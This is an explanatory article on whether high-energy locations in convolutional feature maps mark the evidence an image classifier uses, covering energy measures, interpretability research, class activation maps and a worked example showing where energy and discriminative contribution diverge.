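# High-energy regions of convolutional feature maps as a proxy for discriminative evidence in image classification

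## Feature maps, energy and the assumption

Image classification means assigning a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as dog or truck. For most of the 2010s the standard tool was the convolutional neural network (CNN), which turns the picture into a coarse grid, with a list of numbers in each cell, and computes one score per class from that grid. (Transformers, a different design, have taken over much of computer vision since 2021, according to the Stanford lecture slides by Li, Adeli and colleagues (2025), *Image Classification with CNNs*.) The numbers are large in some cells and close to zero in others, and their overall size in a cell is called its energy. Many methods treat the high-energy cells as the ones that matter for the classification. Energy is easy to compute and needs no labels, which explains some of its appeal. Whether it picks out the right cells depends a good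 deal on what it means for a cell to matter.

### From image to class score

A colour image enters the network as three stacked grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. The network's basic operation is convolution, in which a filter, a small block of weights, slides across the image. At each position, the network multiplies each weight by the value beneath it, adds up the products and adds a constant. Li and colleagues give the example of a 32 × 32 image and a 5 × 5 filter. The filter spans all three colours, so it has 5 × 5 × 3 = 75 weights. It fits in 28 positions across and 28 down, which gives a 28 × 28 grid of responses. A response is large where the image patch resembles the pattern in the weights.

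One filter's responses across the whole grid make up a channel. Six filters give six channels, and the stack of them is the feature map, here 6 × 28 × 28 numbers. The same stack also reads the other way: at each of the 784 locations there is a list of six numbers, one from every channel. That list is the location vector, and energy is a property of it. (Terms vary between papers. *Selective Convolutional Descriptor Aggregation for Fine-Grained Image Retrieval* (2016) uses "feature map" for a single channel and "descriptor" for the location vector.)

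After a convolution, most networks apply ReLU, which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. The next layer convolves the resulting feature map as the first layer convolved the image. Training sets all the weights through many small adjustments that reduce the error on labelled examples. After training, first-layer filters often respond to oriented edges and opposing colours, while deeper ones tend to respond to larger structures such as eyes or letters.

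Networks also shrink the grid. Max pooling keeps only the largest value in each small window of a channel. In the usual design, each pooling step roughly halves the height and width, and the next convolution roughly doubles the number of channels (Birchfield, 2026, *Introduction to Computer Vision*). VGG-16, which much of this literature uses, reduces a 224 × 224 image to a 7 × 7 grid with 512 channels, or 49 location vectors of 512 numbers each.

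How much of the image can affect one location vector? That region is the location's receptive field, and it grows with depth. For a network with a single path from input to output, *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) gives its width as

$$r_0 = 1 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} (k_l - 1)\prod_{i=1}^{l-1} s_i$$

where $k_l$ is the width of the window in layer $l$ and $s_i$ is the stride, the number of cells the window moves at each step. For the output of VGG-16's tenth convolutional layer the formula gives 92 pixels, with neighbouring locations 8 pixels apart. Wang, Morariu and Davis (2016), in *Learning a Discriminative Filter Bank within a CNN for Fine-grained Recognition*, chose that layer because its patches are small and closely spaced. At the final 7 × 7 grid the same formula gives 212 pixels, with neighbours 32 apart. In a 224-pixel image, then, a location near the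 middle of the final grid can draw on almost the entire picture.

Many networks reduce each channel of the feature map to one number before classifying the image. Global average pooling takes the channel's mean over all locations, and global max pooling takes its largest value. Both produce a vector $g$ with one entry per channel and discard where each filter responded. Discarding location can help. Birchfield trained a small CNN with global max pooling to tell plus signs from circles near the centre of an image, then moved the shapes to the corners. The CNN still scored 100%, against 73.3% for a network without convolution.

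Average pooling uses every location to calculate a channel's value, while max pooling uses only the location with the highest response. Wang and colleagues replaced max pooling with average pooling in the part of their network that detects small patches, and accuracy in classifying bird species fell from 85.8% to 80.4%. Their explanation is that max pooling trains each filter to respond very strongly at one place, while average pooling trains it to respond weakly all over.

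The final linear layer multiplies the pooled vector by a separate set of weights for each class $k$:

$$z_k = \sum_c w_{k,c}\, g_c + b_k$$

The score $z_k$ is the class's logit. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The ratio of two classes' softmax probabilities is $p_a / p_b = e^{z_a - z_b}$, which depends only on the difference between their logits. Logits of 6 and 5 give odds of about 2.7 to 1, and so do logits of 10 and 9, so image content that adds 4 to both logits does not help distinguish the two classes.

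### Energy and its variants

Write $x_c$ for the value of channel $c$ at some location, and $C$ for the number of channels. The energy of that location is the ordinary (Euclidean, or L2) length of its location vector:

$$E = \sqrt{\sum_{c=1}^{C} x_c^2}$$

Wang and colleagues use this definition. Their input images are 448 pixels wide, so the tenth convolutional layer produces a 56 × 56 grid, or 3,136 energies per image.

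Energy is class-agnostic. Its formula does not include a class, so the map is the same whether we are trying to explain a prediction of "dog" or "truck". A class activation map, by contrast, weights the channels by one chosen class's output weights. An energy map is still specific to one layer of one network, as well as to the image. In *Paying More Attention to Attention*, Zagoruyko and Komodakis (2016) found that the strongest activations in the middle layers of a face recognition network were around the eyes, nose and lips, while those in the top layers covered the whole face.

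Other papers measure the size of a location's vector differently. *Parameter-Free Spatial Attention Network for Person Re-Identification* (2018) sums the channels and uses the total to indicate the location's importance. *Parameter-Free Average Attention Improves Convolutional Neural Network Performance (Almost) Free of Charge* (2022) averages them, and *Label-guided Attention Distillation for Lane Segmentation* (2023) averages their absolute values. Zagoruyko and Komodakis consider the sum of absolute values, the sum of their powers, and the largest absolute value.

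Most of these differences are cosmetic. After ReLU nothing is negative, so the sum, the mean and the mean absolute value all put the locations of an image in the same order. The sum of squares is just energy squared, so it always gives the same order as energy. What can change the order is the choice between adding values, adding squares and taking the maximum. Two made-up location vectors with four channels show it:

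| Measure | Formula | (6, 0, 0, 0) | (2, 2, 2, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy (L2 length) | $\sqrt{\sum_c x_c^2}$ | 6 | 4 |
| Sum of squares | $\sum_c x_c^2$ | 36 | 16 |
| Largest absolute value | $\max_c \lvert x_c \rvert$ | 6 | 2 |
| Sum over channels | $\sum_c x_c$ | 6 | 8 |
| Mean absolute value | $\frac{1}{C}\sum_c \lvert x_c \rvert$ | 1.5 | 2 |

The first location has higher energy than the second but a lower sum, because squaring favors one strong filter response while adding favors many moderate ones. With 512 channels, two locations with identical sums can differ in energy by a factor of up to $\sqrt{512}$, about 23.

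Without ReLU, the plain sum has a further problem, because positive and negative values cancel. The vector (5, −5, 0, 0) sums to zero, but its energy is about 7.1. Some measures at a given location also depend on the rest of the image. *Knowledge Transfer Based Fine-grained Visual Classification* (2020) multiplies each channel by its average over the image before averaging across channels, so a filter that responds over a wide area counts for more at every location.

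The word "energy" has other meanings in related work. In *PENet+*, An, Kim and colleagues (2026) use it for a filter's average absolute response over a whole image, which ranks filters but doesn't distinguish locations within the image. The "energy score" of energy-based models also differs from the energy of a location, because it is a single number for an entire input.

### Drawing an energy map

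An energy map is a small grid of numbers that can be shown as a heatmap over a photograph. The usual method is to divide every value by the largest one and then enlarge the grid to the size of the image by bilinear interpolation, which gives each pixel a weighted average of the nearest grid values. Plotting software then converts the numbers to colours and blends them with the photograph. *FAME* (Zhang and Günther, 2026) describes the scaling and interpolation steps for Grad-CAM, a related kind of map.

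Both steps affect what a viewer sees. Dividing by the maximum makes the brightest spot exactly 1 in every image, even one where no filter responded strongly, so colours can't be compared between maps. The same is true when Zagoruyko and Komodakis scale the whole map to unit length, and when *Knowledge Transfer Based Fine-grained Visual Classification* shifts and scales it to zero mean and unit standard deviation. The choice of measure also affects the display, even where the ranking is identical. A location with half the maximum energy appears at half brightness on an energy map but at quarter brightness on a map of squared energy, so the squared map looks more sharply focused.

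Enlarging VGG-16's final grid spreads 49 values over 50,176 pixels, and the smooth outlines come from the interpolation. Wang and colleagues avoid interpolation by giving each pixel the energy of the highest-energy patch that covers it. Setting a threshold produces a definite region instead of a gradient of colour. *Selective Convolutional Descriptor Aggregation* keeps the locations whose channel sum exceeds the mean for that image, as *Unsupervised Object Discovery and Co-Localization by Deep Descriptor Transforming* (2017) recounts.

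A location vector describes the pixels directly beneath it only roughly, so a heatmap can also mislead viewers about which pixels produced a bright spot. Zhang and Günther tested this for one location at a time by changing the image in 500 small steps, each chosen to push the values at that location towards zero, and recording which pixels had changed. In a photograph of a bear, some locations in the final 7 × 7 grid of ResNet-101 (a much deeper network than VGG-16) depended mainly on the head or an ear, while others depended on large parts of the body and the background. In deep face recognition networks, locations in the top row drew on the centre of the face. The published pictures cover only a few images, but one would expect something like this from the receptive-field arithmetic.

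### The assumption

The assumption is that, of two locations in the same feature map of an image, the one with higher energy is more informative for classifying that image.

Zagoruyko and Komodakis openly call it an "implicit assumption" of their method that the absolute value of an activation indicates how important that neuron is for the given input. Wang and colleagues describe their energy map as imperfect but a "reasonable indicator of useful patches". This means that high-energy locations are informative more often than the rest, and the ranking doesn't have to hold for every pair among 3,136 locations. The claim is still vague, because "informative" can mean at least three things, and the literature doesn't keep them separate.

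The weakest reading of the assumption is that a high-energy region contains an object. *Selective Convolutional Descriptor Aggregation* uses its thresholded map this way, and also assumes that each image shows one main object and nothing from other categories. This reading is only about what the image shows, so one can check it against a hand-drawn outline of the object without the classifier's output.

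On a second reading, the model's output depends on the region, so altering the region would alter the scores. Zagoruyko and Komodakis have this in mind when they describe their maps as showing where a network focuses to reach its decision. But the output can depend on a region that contains no part of the object. Birchfield trained a small network to tell cats from cars after adding a white 5 × 5 square to the corner of every car image in the training set. The network scored 98.0% on test images with the square and 63.0% on clean ones, so its output plainly depended on the corner, where there was no part of any car.

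A region that lies on an object isn't guaranteed to matter to the network either, since parts of the object may play no role in the classification. Zhang and Günther compared several kinds of heatmap (none of them energy maps) on ImageNet photographs. FullGradCAM overlapped best with the objects' bounding boxes but was not the best at finding pixels the networks relied on. Removing the top 10% of pixels did more damage when Zhang and Günther's own method chose them, with a score of 0.43 against 0.25 for FullGradCAM, though FullGradCAM was slightly ahead at 50% removal.

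The third and strongest claim is that the region provides discriminative evidence, meaning that it raises the true class's logit more than it raises those of rival classes. Such a region must affect the output, so the third claim implies the second. The second does not imply the third, because a region can also affect the output by raising the logits of two competing classes equally or by favouring the wrong class.

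The gap is widest in fine-grained classification, which distinguishes sub-categories of one broad category. Wang and colleagues use three standard datasets: CUB-200-2011 (11,788 images of 200 kinds of bird), Stanford Cars (16,185 images of 196 classes of car) and FGVC-Aircraft (10,000 images of 100 classes of aircraft). Every CUB-200-2011 image contains a bird, so finding the bird doesn't help identify its kind, which may depend on a spot of colour or the shape of a beak. In a photograph of a Volkswagen Beetle, a network not yet trained on car models had high energy at both the wheel and the headlight, but according to Wang and colleagues, only the headlight helps to identify a Beetle.

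## Where the assumption comes from

The habit of describing a cell by whatever excites it most is older than computer vision. Neuroscientists place an electrode beside a single neuron, show the animal a series of pictures and listen for the neuron to fire. In 1958 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel were showing a cat light and dark round spots, but the neurons in its visual cortex stayed silent. After several hours on one cell, they slid a black dot into the ophthalmoscope and the cell suddenly "went off like a machine gun", as Hubel is quoted in *The life of the cortical column*, a history of the research. Simple cells in this part of the cat's brain respond to edges, so neuroscientists call them edge detectors. That label describes what excites the cell but doesn't cover what the rest of the brain does when it fires.

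### One unit, many images

CNNs suit this method because a researcher can run any number of images through the network and read off every activation. In the literature, the unit under study is usually one channel and sometimes one channel at one location. *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation* (2013) treats a single unit as if it were an object detector. The procedure computes the unit's activation on about 10 million image regions, sorts the regions from highest to lowest, drops overlapping duplicates and displays the top ones. Because it doesn't average the regions, it shows both kinds when a unit responds to two different things.

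An image patch that excites a unit also contains details that play no part in exciting it. To isolate the pattern responsible, Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, traced activations back to the pixels. They trained a network on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs and took the nine strongest activations of each channel they examined. For each activation, they set everything else in the layer to zero and ran the layers in reverse, using the recorded positions of the maxima to undo the pooling, then applying ReLU and flipped copies of the filters. The result is a partial picture of the structure that excited the channel.

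Channels in the second layer responded to corners and to combinations of edge and colour. Those in the third responded to textures such as mesh, and some in the fourth to dog faces or birds' legs. Some in the fifth responded to whole objects, such as keyboards. The nine patches for one fifth-layer channel seemed to have nothing in common until the reconstructions showed that the channel was responding to the grass behind the objects. Grass might help a classifier, since some animals stand on it more often than others, but the nine patches don't show whether it does.

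Zeiler and Fergus wrote that because they had trained the network to discriminate between classes, the reconstructions "implicitly show which parts of the input image are discriminative". This is close to the assumption that high-energy regions contain discriminative evidence. The reasoning is plausible for the network as a whole, since training is unlikely to keep filters that are no use at all. But a filter that is useful overall may respond strongly to a particular image without helping to classify it.

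### Matching units to concepts

Looking at the images that most activate each unit is slow, and people can disagree about what those images share. *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (2014) made the procedure more systematic. It selects the images that most activate a unit from a set of 200,000. It then makes about 5,000 copies of each selected image, each with a different part covered, and records how much the unit's activation changes to find the region responsible. Paid workers name what the regions have in common. The covering step measures a region's effect on the unit's activation, not on the class score.

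Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced most of the human work with a dataset called Broden, in which nearly every image has labels at the level of pixels. The labels cover 584 kinds of object and 234 object parts, along with scenes, materials, textures and colours. The method handles each unit as follows:

1. Run every image in the dataset through the network and collect the unit's activation at every location.
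2. Find the threshold $T_k$ that unit $k$ exceeds at only 0.5% of all those locations.
3. Enlarge the unit's map for each image to the size of the label mask by bilinear interpolation, and keep the pixels that reach the threshold. These pixels form the mask $M_k$.
4. Compare the mask with the pixels $L_c$ that carry the label of concept $c$, adding up over the dataset:

$$\text{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum |M_k \cap L_c|}{\sum |M_k \cup L_c|}$$

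5. Give the unit the name of the concept with the highest score, provided that score is above 0.04.

IoU (intersection over union) is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap. The cut-off of 0.04 is lenient, since a mask and a concept of equal area need to share only about 8% of their pixels to reach it. Bau and colleagues report that other cut-offs change the number of detectors but not how networks compare. They also checked the names with human raters. In the fifth convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early ImageNet network that they had retrained to recognise scenes, raters accepted 71% of the automatic names as descriptive, against 91% of names written by people. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%.

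In their next experiment, which bears directly on energy, Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to the 256 channels of that fifth layer, replacing each channel with a mixture of all of them. The number of distinct concepts with a matching unit fell by 80%. Classification could still be exactly as accurate, because the next layer can undo the rotation before doing anything else. They concluded that interpretability and discriminative power are different properties, and they state that their score does not measure discriminative power.

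Rotation also leaves the length of every vector unchanged, so the rotated layer has exactly the same energy map as the original but only a fifth as many concept detectors. An energy map therefore can't be a count of the recognisable detectors that are firing.

Later work has questioned whether the strongest activations are enough to describe even a single unit. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs trained* (2020) gives the example of unit 183 in AlexNet's fifth layer. The image that activated it most was a flat-coated retriever, and people saw dogs in synthetic images made to activate it. But a selectivity measure based on the average activation for each class gave "monitor".

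Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured how much of a channel's effect comes from the images that activate it most. They set each channel of ResNet-50 to zero, one at a time, and recorded the change in accuracy and loss on every image in the ImageNet validation set. On average, the top 15 images accounted for 0.258% of a channel's total effect, the top 2% for 10.22%, and the top half for 77.46%. One channel responded to snow and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones, so a description based only on its top images would have been misleading.

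Strong activations tend to matter more than weak ones, which gives some support to using energy as a proxy. The top 2% of images had about five times the effect of an average 2%, and the advantage was larger in later layers. But Oikarinen and Weng add up the sizes of the effects regardless of whether the channel improved or worsened the prediction. They also compare a channel's activation across images, while an energy map compares locations within one image.

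### From units to places

An energy map uses the same activations as these methods, but it combines all the units in one image instead of examining one unit across many images, and it is used to find which places matter rather than what a unit detects. The first papers below to weight places by summed activation date from 2015 and 2016, before Network Dissection. Zagoruyko and Komodakis list Zeiler and Fergus's reconstructions among earlier ways of visualising attention, so the two lines of work were connected, but neither provides an argument for the other.

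Combining all units in an energy map requires that their activations be comparable. Finding a unit's top-activating images doesn't require this, because the unit is compared only with itself, and neither does Network Dissection, which gives each unit its own threshold. Suppose that unit A exceeds 40 at only 0.5% of locations, and unit B exceeds 4 equally rarely. At one location A is at 20 and B is at 0, and at another A is at 0 and B is at 8. The energy map favours the first location, with an energy of 20 against 8, even though 20 is only half of A's threshold and 8 is exceptional for B, at twice its threshold.

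Zeiler and Fergus noticed during training that a few first-layer filters dominated the others, so they scaled down any filter whose weights grew past a fixed size. They called this step crucial, especially in the first layer.

Treating a detected feature as important requires a further assumption about how later layers use the activations. A strong response to wheels matters for "car" only if the later layers give wheels some weight in the "car" score. Energy is computed without those weights, whereas *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (2015), which introduced class activation maps, uses the weights to rank the units for each class.

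Zeiler and Fergus had published examples of the gap in 2013. In two of their three photographs, the place with the strongest response in the top layer was not the place that mattered most to the classifier. They slid a grey square across each photograph and, for each position, recorded the total activation of the channel that had responded most strongly and the probability of the correct class. In a picture of a Pomeranian, both fell when the square covered the dog's face. In a picture of a car, the strongest channel responded to text on the bodywork, but the classifier was most sensitive to the wheel. In the last picture, the strongest channel responded to people's faces, but the probability of the correct class depended on the dog. They attributed the mismatch to the classifier's use of many channels. Energy also uses many channels, so it might have done better than the single strongest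 channel on these pictures.

*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020), a later paper from the same group as Network Dissection, examined the importance of units as a separate question. It studied a VGG-16 trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene. Units in the last convolutional layer matched 51 classes of object, including airplanes, although the training labels named only scenes. A few units were important for classification, and units that were important to more classes also tended to match a concept more closely. This links a unit's importance to how closely it matches a concept, but it doesn't show that the strength of a unit's response in a given image measures its importance.

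### Summed activations in image search

Weighting locations by their activation became common because it was useful, and one of the early uses was image search, where the task is to find other pictures of the same thing, such as a particular Paris landmark. A common approach adds up each image's location vectors into a single vector, then finds the images with the closest vectors. This approach uses no class scores and doesn't require training the network on the landmarks.

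Plain addition treats all places alike. An earlier method, SPoC, gave more weight to the centre of the image, on the guess that this is where the subject will be. Kalantidis, Mellina and Osindero (2015), in *Cross-dimensional Weighting for Aggregated Deep Convolutional Features*, let the activations set the weights. Writing $S_{ij}$ for the sum over all channels at location $(i,j)$, the weight is

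$$\alpha_{ij} = \left(\frac{S_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{m,n} S_{mn}^2}}\right)^{1/2}$$

A location whose activations sum to four times those of another gets twice the weight. It therefore adds eight times as much to the total, instead of four times as much without the weighting. This increases the influence of high-activation locations, which already dominate a summed vector.

Kalantidis and colleagues found that the weights were high where many channels were active together. They suggested that this might be useful because many active channels can combine in many different ways and so can tell more things apart. But they only speculated about this, writing "We speculate that these locations are more discriminative".

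They measured search quality by mean average precision, which reaches 1 when every correct image ranks above every wrong one. With 512 numbers per image, weighting raised it from 0.786 to 0.797 on pictures of Paris and from 0.697 to 0.708 on those of Oxford. With only 128 numbers, the gains were larger, from 0.699 to 0.746 on Paris and from 0.625 to 0.641 on Oxford. Replacing SPoC's preference for the centre with their weighting improved results on Paris by around 4%.

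These figures give only modest support to the idea that active places are the informative ones. The gains at 512 dimensions are about as large as the differences between ways of scaling the weights, which Kalantidis and colleagues call very small. The full method also uses a second set of weights that boosts channels that respond in few places and turns down those that respond nearly everywhere. Part of the improvement therefore comes from discounting widespread activation, which energy would count in full. *Selective Convolutional Descriptor Aggregation* used the same channel sum a year later.

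### Attention maps for training smaller networks

Zagoruyko and Komodakis gave the summed activations a more suggestive name, attention maps, and used them for distillation. In distillation a large trained network, the teacher, helps to train a smaller one, the student. The usual method has the student imitate the teacher's class probabilities. In attention transfer, the student also imitates the teacher's map of where activations are strong. The training loss is

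$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + \frac{\beta}{2}\sum_j \left\lVert \frac{Q_S^j}{\lVert Q_S^j\rVert_2} - \frac{Q_T^j}{\lVert Q_T^j\rVert_2}\right\rVert_2$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}}$ is the ordinary classification loss, $\beta$ sets how much the imitation counts, and $Q_S^j$ and $Q_T^j$ are the student's and teacher's maps at the $j$-th pair of layers. The division by length means that only the pattern counts, so the student doesn't have to match the teacher's overall level of activation. In most experiments the map was energy squared.

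The table gives their error rates in per cent. CIFAR-10 contains small photographs in ten classes, and Scenes contains indoor scenes.

| Dataset | Student alone | Usual distillation | Attention transfer | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8.77 | 7.41 | 7.93 | 6.31 |
| CUB-200-2011 (birds) | 28.5 | 27.0 | 27.0 | 26.5 |
| Scenes | 28.2 | 28.1 | 27.1 | 26.0 |
| ImageNet | 30.4 | no gain | 29.3 | 26.1 |

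Attention transfer helped in every row. On CIFAR-10 it also did better than having the student copy the full set of activations, which gave an error of 8.51. The formula made little difference, since the sum of absolute values gave 7.99 and the largest absolute value gave 8.08. In Zagoruyko and Komodakis's table, attention transfer ties with the usual distillation on birds and beats it by one point on scenes. They describe the reverse in their text, a wide margin on birds and a tie on scenes, and suggest that attention matters more in fine-grained recognition.

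The maps therefore contain something worth copying, but their high-energy regions may not be the important ones. The loss penalises a mismatch anywhere, so the student may gain as much from matching the teacher's weak activations as its strong ones. Zagoruyko and Komodakis also tried transferring a map of how sensitive the teacher's loss was to each pixel, which is a more direct measure of importance. In that comparison, the student's error fell from 13.5 to 12.1 with the sensitivity map and to 11.2 with the activation map. These were single runs and the two methods needed different teachers, so the gap may not mean much. If it does, a map's usefulness for training is not the same as how well it shows which regions matter to the output.

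Zagoruyko and Komodakis's other evidence was visual. Activation maps overlapped with the predicted objects, and the overlap was closer in more accurate networks. They also considered it clear that the most discriminative regions, such as the face of a wolf, had the highest activations, but they don't report measuring which regions were discriminative. At one point their argument becomes circular because they treat what they had introduced as an implicit assumption as a definition. They write that raising activations to a higher power puts more weight on the locations with the highest activations, "i.e., puts more weight to the most discriminative parts".

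Later papers mostly dropped the caution. *Parameter-Free Spatial Attention Network for Person Re-Identification* treats the channel sum at each location as its importance. Its network applies a softmax to the sums and multiplies each location's vector by the resulting weight, so strong locations become relatively stronger before the next layer. *Label-guided Attention Distillation for Lane Segmentation* repeats the claim linking absolute values to importance without calling it an assumption. It favours activation maps over sensitivity maps partly because distillation with the latter "barely works". Wang and colleagues had meanwhile used energy to choose image patches for recognising birds and cars.

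### Energy maps in 2026: PENet+

The practice is still current. An and colleagues built PENet+ for steganalysis, the detection of hidden messages in photographs. The network classifies images as untouched or carrying a message, and the evidence is changes to pixel values too small for a person to see. PENet+ begins with a bank of fixed filters that bring out fine detail, followed by a convolutional backbone and a transformer-style attention module.

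An and colleagues average the absolute activations over all channels at each location to show where the network attends without tying the map to a class. They rescale the result to between 0 and 1 and overlay it on the photograph. The absolute value matters because their network keeps negative activations. They describe the map as complementary to class activation maps and as a "proxy for residual saliency", where the residual is the faint pattern left after the image's ordinary content is removed.

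An and colleagues also rely on activation strength when they cut the filter bank from 62 filters to 31. One version of PENet+ ranks the filters by average absolute response, and another trains a small network to choose them. They report 94.8% accuracy for "activation-based" selection, against 93.2% for random choices of 31 filters, but elsewhere they give 94.8% as the result for the trained selector. Ranking by response alone reached 93.6% at best. That is about half a point above random selection, which is less than the standard deviation of 0.9 points across repeated training runs of a comparable PENet+ model.

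The maps come from the deepest part of the backbone. An and colleagues compare them with an image of the true changes, made by subtracting the original photograph from the altered one. They read the maps as showing that strong activation in PENet+ is concentrated around the changed pixels, while the older network, PENet, responds to broad background textures. They conclude that their design steers the network towards the parts of the image that carry the message. They make the comparison by eye, on example images, and don't test whether covering the bright regions would change the prediction. They could easily have measured the overlap, because in steganalysis the subtraction gives the location of every altered pixel, information that most users of energy maps lack.

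## How energy enters the class score

Some common networks, such as ResNet-50, end with global average pooling and a single linear layer. In these networks, simple algebra gives each location's exact share of a class score, and energy is one of the factors in that share.

### The class activation map

Write $x_{u,c}$ for the value of channel $c$ at location $u$, and $N$ for the number of locations. Putting the channel means into the formula for the logit and changing the order of the two sums gives

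$$z_k = \sum_c w_{k,c}\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_u x_{u,c}\right) + b_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_u \left(\sum_c w_{k,c}\,x_{u,c}\right) + b_k$$

The inner sum on the right is the dot product $w_k \cdot x_u$ of class $k$'s weight vector and the location vector. The location's contribution to class $k$'s logit is this dot product divided by $N$, which is the same for every location. A class activation map displays the dot product at every location, so the map's average is exactly the logit minus the bias $b_k$. *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* sets the bias to zero because it made little or no difference to classification.

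The derivation requires the linear layer to come straight after the pooling. AlexNet and VGG have several layers with ReLUs in between, so *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* removed those layers, added a convolutional layer and average pooling, and retrained the networks. This raised VGG's error on ImageNet from 31.2% to 33.4%, and AlexNet's from 42.6% to 51.1%, or to 44.9% with two more convolutional layers.

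With global max pooling, each channel contributes to the class score only through the location where its value is highest. A location with the second-highest value in all 512 channels would have very high energy but contribute nothing to the score.

### Energy times alignment

A dot product equals the product of the two vectors' lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Bridging the Gap between Classification and Localization for Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, apply this to the class activation map:

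$$w_k \cdot x_u = \lVert w_k\rVert \; E_u \; \cos\theta_{k,u}$$

Here $E_u$ is the energy at location $u$, and $\theta_{k,u}$ is the angle between the location vector and the class's weight vector. The length $\lVert w_k\rVert$ is the same at every location, so a class's map is energy multiplied by the cosine, up to that constant factor. The cosine runs from −1 to 1 and measures how well the mix of channels at a location matches the mix in the class's weights.

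Since the cosine can't exceed 1, a contribution can't exceed $\lVert w_k\rVert E_u$ in size. A location with no energy contributes nothing to any class, and one with little energy can't contribute much. This is probably the best argument for using energy as a proxy, but high energy only allows a large contribution and doesn't guarantee one. The direction of the location vector determines the contribution's sign and which class benefits.

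### A worked example

In a made-up example, a network with three channels distinguishes car model A from car model B. The output weights are (1, 2, −1) for A and (1, −1, 2) for B, and the feature map has three locations. The table leaves out the division by $N$ and shows the cosines in brackets.

| Location | Location vector | Energy | Contribution to A | Contribution to B | Margin contribution |
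|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel | (6, 0, 0) | 6 | 6 (0.41) | 6 (0.41) | 0 |
| Badge | (1, 2, 0) | 2.24 | 5 (0.91) | −1 (−0.18) | 6 |
| Background | (0, 0, 1) | 1 | −1 (−0.41) | 2 (0.82) | −3 |
| Total | | | 10 | 7 | 3 |

After division by 3, the logits are 3.33 for A and 2.33 for B, and A's probability is 73%. The wheel is the highest-energy location, but setting its vector to zero reduces the totals to 4 and 1, which leaves the margin at 3 and the probability at 73%. Setting the badge's vector to zero instead gives totals of 5 and 8, so the network predicts B.

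Like the energy map, the class activation map for A ranks the wheel first, at 6 against 5 for the badge. The wheel does add the most to A's score, but it adds just as much to B's, so it does not favor A over B. Finding discriminative evidence therefore requires subtracting a rival class's contributions as well as making the map specific to one class.

Energy also limits each location's contribution separately, so several weak locations can together outweigh a strong one. If the background filled three locations instead of one, it would contribute −9 to the margin in total, against the badge's 6, and B would win because of the lowest-energy locations in the image.

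### Subtracting the rival

*Finer-CAM* (Zhang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) builds this subtraction into the map by using the target's logit minus a fraction of the rival's. For an image of a Blue Grosbeak, the ordinary maps for that species and a similar bird, the Grandala, are nearly identical because the blue body raises both logits. Finer-CAM highlights the wings, where the two species differ. It needs only the rival's output weights, not a picture of the rival.

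If the fraction is 1, Finer-CAM's map shows margin contributions, with negative ones set to zero. The default of 0.6 is enough to put the badge first in the car example, at 5.6 against 2.4 for the wheel.

To test the maps, Zhang and colleagues masked the 5% of pixels with the highest values in each map. They measured how far the target's probability fell beyond any fall in the probability of the most similar class. On the CUB-200-2011 bird dataset, this relative drop was 0.101 for Grad-CAM and 0.112 with the subtraction. On a larger set of 525 bird species, the subtraction raised it from 0.174 to 0.192. The gains are consistent but small, and the test favours the method, since a map built from the gap between two classes should do well on a measure of that gap.

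Explaining the softmax probability instead of the logit has a similar effect. The gradient of class A's probability at location $u$ is

$$\frac{\partial p_A}{\partial x_u} = \frac{p_A}{N}\sum_j p_j\,(w_A - w_j)$$

so it compares A with every rival and gives the most weight to the most probable ones. *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* (2025) calls this a weighted contrastive explanation. It also notes that such a method will obviously outperform a logit-based one when the test is the class probability, which is much the same problem as with the Finer-CAM test.

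Another reason to prefer the difference is that it doesn't change when the same constant is added to every class's map. Kim, Choe and colleagues (2021) point out in *Keep CALM and Improve Visual Feature Attribution* that adding such a constant before the softmax leaves the model mathematically identical but changes its class activation maps. In the car example, subtracting 1 from both classes' weights on channel 1 makes the weights (0, 2, −1) and (0, −1, 2). Every probability and margin contribution stays the same, but the wheel's contribution to A drops from 6 to 0 while the badge's drops only from 5 to 4, so the badge now comes first.

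### Rescaling a channel

Energy ignores the classes' weights, so it doesn't change when they shift together, but rescaling a channel can change it without changing the class scores. If we start from the original weights, multiply channel 2 by 10 everywhere and divide its outgoing weights by 10, the weights become (1, 0.2, −1) for A and (1, −0.1, 2) for B, and the badge's vector becomes (1, 20, 0). The badge still contributes 1 + 4 = 5 to A and 1 − 2 = −1 to B, but its energy rises from 2.24 to about 20, and it is now the brightest location by a wide margin.

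Energy ranks the badge first here, which is the right answer. Applying the same change to channel 3 instead gives the background an energy of 10 and ranks it first, even though the background is evidence against A. All three networks compute the same scores for every image, so a user could not determine from their behaviour which energy map is right.

ReLU is what allows this in a real network. For any positive number $s$,

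$$\text{ReLU}(s\,x) = s\,\text{ReLU}(x)$$

Multiplying a filter's weights and bias by a positive factor $s$ multiplies its output by $s$, and dividing the next layer's weights on that channel by $s$ cancels the change. Lebeurrier, Vayer and Gribonval (2026) show this cancellation in *Path-conditioned training* for a network with one neuron, $u\,\text{ReLU}(vx + w)$, where multiplying $v$ and $w$ by a positive $\lambda$ and dividing $u$ by $\lambda$ leaves the function unchanged. A convolutional filter uses the same weights at every location, so the factor applies to the whole channel, as *A White Paper on Neural Network Quantization* (2021) notes. Multiplying the input to average or max pooling by a positive factor multiplies the output by the same factor.

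*Data-Free Quantization Through Weight Equalization and Bias Correction* (2019) rescales a trained network's channels to even out their ranges before storing the weights at low precision. This rescaling could change an energy map even though it doesn't change the network's outputs.

Rescaling also affects the split between energy and cosine. The badge's energy rises ninefold, while its cosine with A's weights falls from 0.91 to 0.17. The length of A's weight vector also falls, and the product of the three stays fixed. High energy and low alignment at a location therefore partly reflect how the network happens to be parameterized.

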